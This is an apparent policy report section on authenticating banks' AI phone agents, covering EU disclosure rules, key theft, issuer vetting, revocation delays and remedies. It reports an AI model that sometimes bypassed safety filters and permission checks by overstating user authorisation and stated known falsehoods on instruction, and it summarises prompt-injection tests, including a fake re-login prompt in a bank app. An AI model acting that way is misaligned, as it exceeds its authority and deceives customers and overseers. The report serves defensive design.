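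- Providers must design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This has applied since 2 August 2026.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes must label them, also since 2 August.
- Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended law.
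- Watermark detection must work across different companies' systems from 2 February 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a law firm's summary.

The first duty covers phone agents, which must disclose that they are AI at the first interaction at the latest, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. There are exceptions for cases where the use of AI is obvious and for some law enforcement systems. Northfield could count as the provider even if Parley built the agent, because under the Commission's guidelines providers include organisations that have a system developed and put it into service under their own name.

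The Commission says the rules are meant to reduce impersonation and fraud, among other harms. Their direct effect on impostors is probably small, because fraudsters have little reason to obey a labelling rule. An impostor's agent could even disclose that it is an AI while falsely claiming to call from Northfield Bank.

Disclosure is more useful when the institution is genuine. A customer who knows she is talking to a machine can ask for a written promise or a member of staff, which might have spared Jake Moffatt his dispute with Air Canada. The marking duty may also reach some impostors indirectly, because it applies to the companies whose tools they use. A commercial voice-cloning service that leaves its output unmarked risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. If the service does mark its output, investigators can check a fraudulent voicemail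 for the mark, but they won't find it if the impostor removed it or cloned the voice with his own software.

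## How identity systems for institutional agents would fail

Nobody seems to have run a full identity system for AI agents that contact the public. Evidence about how one would fail therefore comes from similar systems, such as web certificates and signed phone calls, and from security tests of agents that do other work.

### Stolen and misused keys

The identifier claim depends on keys staying secret, and some stolen keys would do more damage than others. A thief who copied the key of Northfield's card-fraud agent could pose as that agent until its credential expired at 15:00. If he copied the bank's own key, he could appoint as many agents as he liked. An issuer's key would let him create credentials for any organisation, including banks that had never dealt with that issuer.

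In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and its keys were soon used to sign hundreds of false ones, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

An issuer can also misuse its own key. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian issuer, signed 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that devices use to look up domain names. Cloudflare had not asked for them. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, while Apple's, Google's and Mozilla's did not. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate its service.

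Cloudflare's timeline is a rare record of actual revocation times. Fina revoked five of the certificates within 33 minutes. The other seven stayed valid for nine to 102 days, and the average for all 12 was 23 days. Most of the delay came before anyone complained. After Cloudflare sent its warnings, Microsoft blocked the certificates in about nine hours and Fina revoked the last of them in about 18 hours.

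A phone that cannot reach the list of revoked credentials must either accept or reject the call. If it accepts, a stolen key keeps working even after it has been revoked. If it rejects, a customer with a poor connection may miss a genuine fraud warning. In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, but leave the question open.

### Issuers that approve the wrong company

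A credential's ownership claim depends on the issuer's vetting. An issuer that charges a fee for each credential earns as much from an impostor as from a bank, and the impostor's victims bear the loss.

Suppose 1,000 companies apply to an issuer, and one is an impostor who would take £500,000 from the public. A quick check costs the issuer £5 per applicant and a thorough one £80. Thorough checks would cost an extra £75,000 and prevent the £500,000 loss, so they are clearly worthwhile for the public. But they are worthwhile for the issuer only if it expects to bear at least 15% of the loss, through compensation or lost business. (These figures are invented.)

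Phone makers could threaten to stop trusting a careless issuer. The threat would work well against a small issuer but poorly against one that served half the country's banks, because dropping it would also cut off those banks.

American call signing suggests which rules a governing body can easily enforce. In 2025, 99 companies lost their signing permits for not paying fees, and another 99 for not supplying the data used to calculate fees, according to STI-GA. Only seven lost them because the FCC had deleted their filings. The annual report mentions no company that lost its permit for vouching wrongly for calls. An unpaid fee is easy to prove, but finding a company dishonest takes an investigation and may lead to a dispute.

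Even careful vetting can let through a company with a confusing name, such as the second Stripe, in Kentucky, or an impostor's Northfield Banking Services. But that company will have its own legal identifier, so a phone that has stored the real bank's identifier can tell the two apart immediately, while a customer who reads the name on her screen may not. The phone can't do this when an organisation contacts someone for the first time, as a court or a debt collector often does, because it has no stored identifier to compare.

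### Grants that are too broad, or that nobody checks

Limits on an agent's authority tend to rise because the bank notices a grant that is too narrow sooner than one that is too broad. An agent with too narrow a grant keeps having to stop and fetch a member of staff, while nobody may notice an overly broad grant until something goes wrong. Northfield might raise its agent's refund limit from £500 to £5,000 during a computer failure and forget to lower it again. The check on the customer's phone would still pass, because the bank did sign the grant.

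The usual advice is to give a program only the powers its task requires, known as the principle of least privilege. Booth and colleagues ask how to do this when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a response to NIST from the AI company Perplexity, says that agents change core assumptions about where authority ends and how predictable software is.

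Customers can also give their agents too much access. CBS News reported in October 2026, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that banks have detected customers' personal AI agents operating in their accounts. If a customer gives such an agent her password, it can do anything she can do online, and the bank has no separate authorisation to check.

Sometimes the agent itself gets its authority wrong. When Anthropic monitored internal use of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and these cases, together with some even rarer behaviour, made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. A bank's agent might do this more or less often, but 0.01% of 10,000 daily calls would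 be one call a day. Northfield's refund system should therefore check the signed grant directly instead of relying on the agent's account of it.

A caller might also persuade an AI assistant answering the customer's phone that head office had approved an unusual request. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than another of its models, Claude Opus 5. Ordinary software that compares the request with a signed grant cannot be persuaded this way, but many phones might never run such a check. A phone maker could decide that displaying the bank's name was enough, particularly if every bank described its agents' powers differently.

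### A genuine agent with a false message

The content claim can fail even if every key is safe and every grant is sensible. In a prompt injection attack, somebody places instructions in an email, web page or document that an AI agent will read. A language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text, and may mistake the material for instructions. If this happens to Northfield's agent, whatever it then tells the customer will still carry the bank's valid signature.

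In a controlled test, text from an outsider led a bank's AI assistant to show a false request to log in again. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes the test, which was done on the app of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The text was mixed in with the data that the assistant read, and bunq's filters missed it because it looked harmless on its own. The false request appeared inside the bank's real app and could mention the customer's real transactions. Bunq has since fixed the flaw. Vissers and Van hamme's company sells protection for AI agents, but the example is still troubling because banks tell customers to open the app when they doubt a phone call.

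*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in January 2025, tested this weakness in an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. British and American testers then developed attacks for that particular model and tried them on tasks held back for testing, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time. Repeated attempts raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

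That model is now two years old, and newer ones resist much better. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Competitors could read the agent's earlier conversation before they wrote their attacks, which real criminals usually can't do. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

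Anthropic later reported that known attacks, many of them from such competitions, succeeded against its Claude Fable 5.1 model 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure for the best model from another company was 9.2%. Fable 5.1 did much worse against an attacker trained to find weaknesses. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks, the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 tasks, or in 18 with extra safeguards on. The test favoured the attacker, which had trained on the same tasks against earlier models. Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, failed in only 5 tasks with the safeguards on, so a bank can't assume that the most capable model is the safest.

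In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Recent models had scored almost perfectly against human attackers, but a more capable automated attacker could still reliably mislead them, and their resistance fell as the attacker improved. The Gemini models in the study ran without the separate protections Google normally puts around them.

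Other tests from late 2026 suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal:

- *INFUSE* (2026) found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across the models it tested, as judged by another AI model, or 15.4% by a simpler automatic check. The agents almost never responded by refusing the task.
- *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents from files they are given. Misleading files succeeded 10.7% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.7% with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

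If Parley, which runs Northfield's agent, switched to a cheaper model, customers would still see the bank's name. Northfield could require new approval for each change of model, but it could enforce this only if Parley reported the change or the bank's own checks detected it.

We can't tell from these percentages what share of ordinary calls would go wrong, because nobody knows how often attackers would try. But even a low success rate would be a problem for an institution with many customers. If an attacker's text reached the agent in 10,000 conversations and worked 0.1% of the time, ten customers would get a false message from a genuine agent.

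An agent can also be wrong without any attack, as Air Canada's chatbot was. Or a bank might instruct its agent to mislead people. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it followed instructions to state something it knew to be false more often than Anthropic's other recent models did. If a bank's agent followed such an instruction, the content claim would be true, because the agent would be telling the customer what the bank meant to tell her. A signature would at least help her prove who was responsible.

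### How much harm comes before revocation

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much harm impostors could do with valid credentials:

Harmful contacts = rogue issuers × contacts per day × days until revocation

In this invented example, 100 issuers each receive one application from an impostor, and four rogue issuers, whether careless or dishonest, approve it. Each of the four approved impostors then contacts 5,000 people a day for 20 days, until the issuer revokes the credential. That delay is slightly shorter than the average in the Fina case.

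| Situation | Rogue issuers | Contacts per day for each impostor | Days until revocation | Harmful contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 5,000 | 20 | 400,000 |
| Vetting improves from 96% to 97% accuracy | 3 | 5,000 | 20 | 300,000 |
| New agents may make only 1,000 contacts a day | 4 | 1,000 | 20 | 80,000 |
| Revocation takes one day | 4 | 5,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Revocation takes one hour | 4 | 5,000 | 1/24 | about 830 |
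| Revocation takes 102 days, as in Fina's slowest case | 4 | 5,000 | 102 | 2,040,000 |

Halving any of the three factors halves the harm. Improving speed can matter more than a small gain in vetting accuracy because speed has much more room to improve. Fina's delays ranged from one minute to 102 days, and robocall campaigns had run for an average of 387 days before the earliest matching call in the FTC's files.

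The formula makes fast revocation look slightly better than it is, because an impostor who expects to lose his credential tomorrow can rent more computers and make all 100,000 of his calls today. Limiting contacts by new agents would prevent this, and phone companies could enforce the limit for calls because they already handle each one.

He can also apply again under a new company name. Suppose he returns a week after each revocation. He would make about 1.35 million calls a year if revocation took 20 days, and about 230,000 if it took one day. Faster revocation would then prevent 83% of the harm instead of 95%. Better vetting would make it harder for him to return.

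### Failures that need no attacker

As long as most genuine agents lack credentials, an impostor can call without one and not stand out. Customers may also misread a credential, as people have misread verification ticks and company names.

People without smartphones would get no automatic check. If other people's phones rejected impostors, criminals might concentrate on landline users, many of whom are old. Singapore's figures suggest that fraud does not move in full from one channel to another, but even a partial shift would hurt the people with the least protection.

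Some organisations may find credentials too expensive. STI-GA's yearly fees for 2026 range from $450 for the smallest phone companies to $97,500 for the largest. Even $450 could be a lot for a food bank or a village council, which would also have to pay for vetting and software. Forty of the 99 companies that lost their permits over unpaid fees later paid and got them back, but reinstatement can take five business days. A small clinic that forgot a bill might spend a week unable to convince patients that its calls were genuine.

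Phones would also reject some genuine calls. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 calls in institutions' names are fake, and that phones catch 99% of the fakes but wrongly reject 1% of the genuine calls. They would block 99 fake calls and 999 genuine ones. Expired credentials and wrongly set clocks could cause many of these errors. A customer might miss a warning about her card and never learn why.

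The records that make agents accountable create a privacy problem. A bank's log shows which customers it suspected of fraud or chased for debts, and a tax ministry's log may show whom it is investigating. If Parley runs agents for several institutions, a thief who broke into its systems could read all of their logs. Public logs should therefore list only the agents' credentials, not their calls. Checking whether a credential has been revoked can also reveal who is calling. To avoid this, a phone could get a recent signed statement from the agent that its credential is still valid. This uses less data than downloading the whole list of revoked credentials, but a revoked credential keeps working until its last statement expires.

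A central register can also stall. During the US government shutdown in 2025, some FCC databases were unavailable or out of date, and the administrator of the American call-signing system had to stop approving new companies until the government reopened. If agents had needed new credentials from such a body every hour, a shutdown could have left even approved organisations unable to authenticate their agents.

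A government could do the same deliberately. If it controlled the register, it could revoke the credentials of a newspaper, a charity or an opposition party, and people's phones would then warn them not to trust the organisation's calls. Requiring notice, a hearing and a right of appeal would protect against this, but these steps take time, and the formula shows the harm of leaving a real impostor connected in the meantime. As a compromise, the register could be allowed to suspend an agent immediately for a day or two, with an independent decision required for any longer ban.

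### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Where organisations have used something similar | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Inside companies, with SPIFFE | A failure in renewal stops genuine agents |
| Public logs of credentials | Web certificates | Somebody has to watch the logs |
| Independent vetting | Call signing and email logos | Higher fees, slower approval and fewer issuers |
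| Limits on what an agent may do when it makes contact | Bank texts without links | Customers have to take an extra step |
| Human confirmation of large acts | Banks' checks on risky payments | Staff time and delay |

Short-lived credentials limit the damage when a mistake isn't noticed right away. Fina's 12 certificates were each valid for a year, and they were usable for a combined 276 days before their revocation. If each had lasted only a week, the total could not have exceeded about 49 days. This benefit depends on the issuer noticing the mistake before it renews the credential. If renewal is automatic, the impostor keeps a valid credential.

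Public logs have been tested the longest. Engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for web certificates, after the DigiNotar break-in. Several independent operators run the logs, and many browsers now reject any certificate that lacks proof that at least two logs have recorded it.

All 12 of Fina's certificates appeared in the logs, but Cloudflare missed them for about 18 months, even though it runs a log and a service that warns other companies about this problem. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also received too many alerts to review by hand and had not turned them on for all its domains. Outsiders noticed the certificates first, but Cloudflare's staff mishandled two private reports before they picked up a public one. The public one, *Mis-issued Certificates for SAN iPAddress* (Zhang, 2025), pointed out that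 three of the certificates were still valid.

The logs did help, because outsiders couldn't have found the mistake without them. A single case is also a poor guide to how often owners catch mistakes quickly. But few banks have Cloudflare's expertise, and a small charity would probably never check the logs. A regulator or trade association could watch them for its members and search for similar names as well as exact ones. Phones would have to reject any credential missing from the logs, because otherwise a dishonest issuer could leave out its worst ones.

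STI-GA has started working with an outside agency that will run background checks on other countries' call-signing authorities before American phone companies rely on their signatures. STI-GA is also strict about who may issue certificates, and none of the companies that applied in 2025 passed its review. This strictness leaves customers with fewer issuers to choose from. When one issuer closed that autumn, its customers had to move to another.

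Northfield could also apply the card-fraud agent's rule to every contact its agents start, so that none of them could ask for codes, passwords or payments. A genuine request for a £25 fee would then have to wait until the customer opened the app. If phones enforced the rule, even an impostor with a stolen key could not send her a signed demand for money, although he could still ask for it aloud. Singapore's banks took a similar step when they removed links from their texts, but the effect of that step alone is unknown.

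Inside the bank, the equivalent is to restrict which systems the agent can use. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, reports that organisations have begun to apply least privilege and other established security practices to their agents. Vissers and Van hamme recommend giving an assistant only the data it needs for the customer's question, since text it never reads cannot mislead it. This makes the assistant less useful when a customer asks something unexpected.

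A person should probably decide on any act that the bank cannot undo. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection were no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker, and advised against using an agent where an attack could cause irreversible damage. Attackers using the same methods might also succeed eventually. If one attempt in 2,000 worked, a run of 6,000 failures would still occur about 5% of the time.

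Confirmation works only if the person approving sees what will really happen. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a successful attack usually had to hide itself from the user as well as cause harm, and thousands did both. Northfield's staff should therefore read the amount and the receiving account from the payment system rather than the agent's summary. If 2% of 10,000 daily calls led to a large refund, and each refund took three minutes to check, the bank would need ten hours of staff time a day. A bank could manage that, but if it set the limit so low that half the calls needed approval, it would need 250 hours a day and prompt fatigue would become likely.
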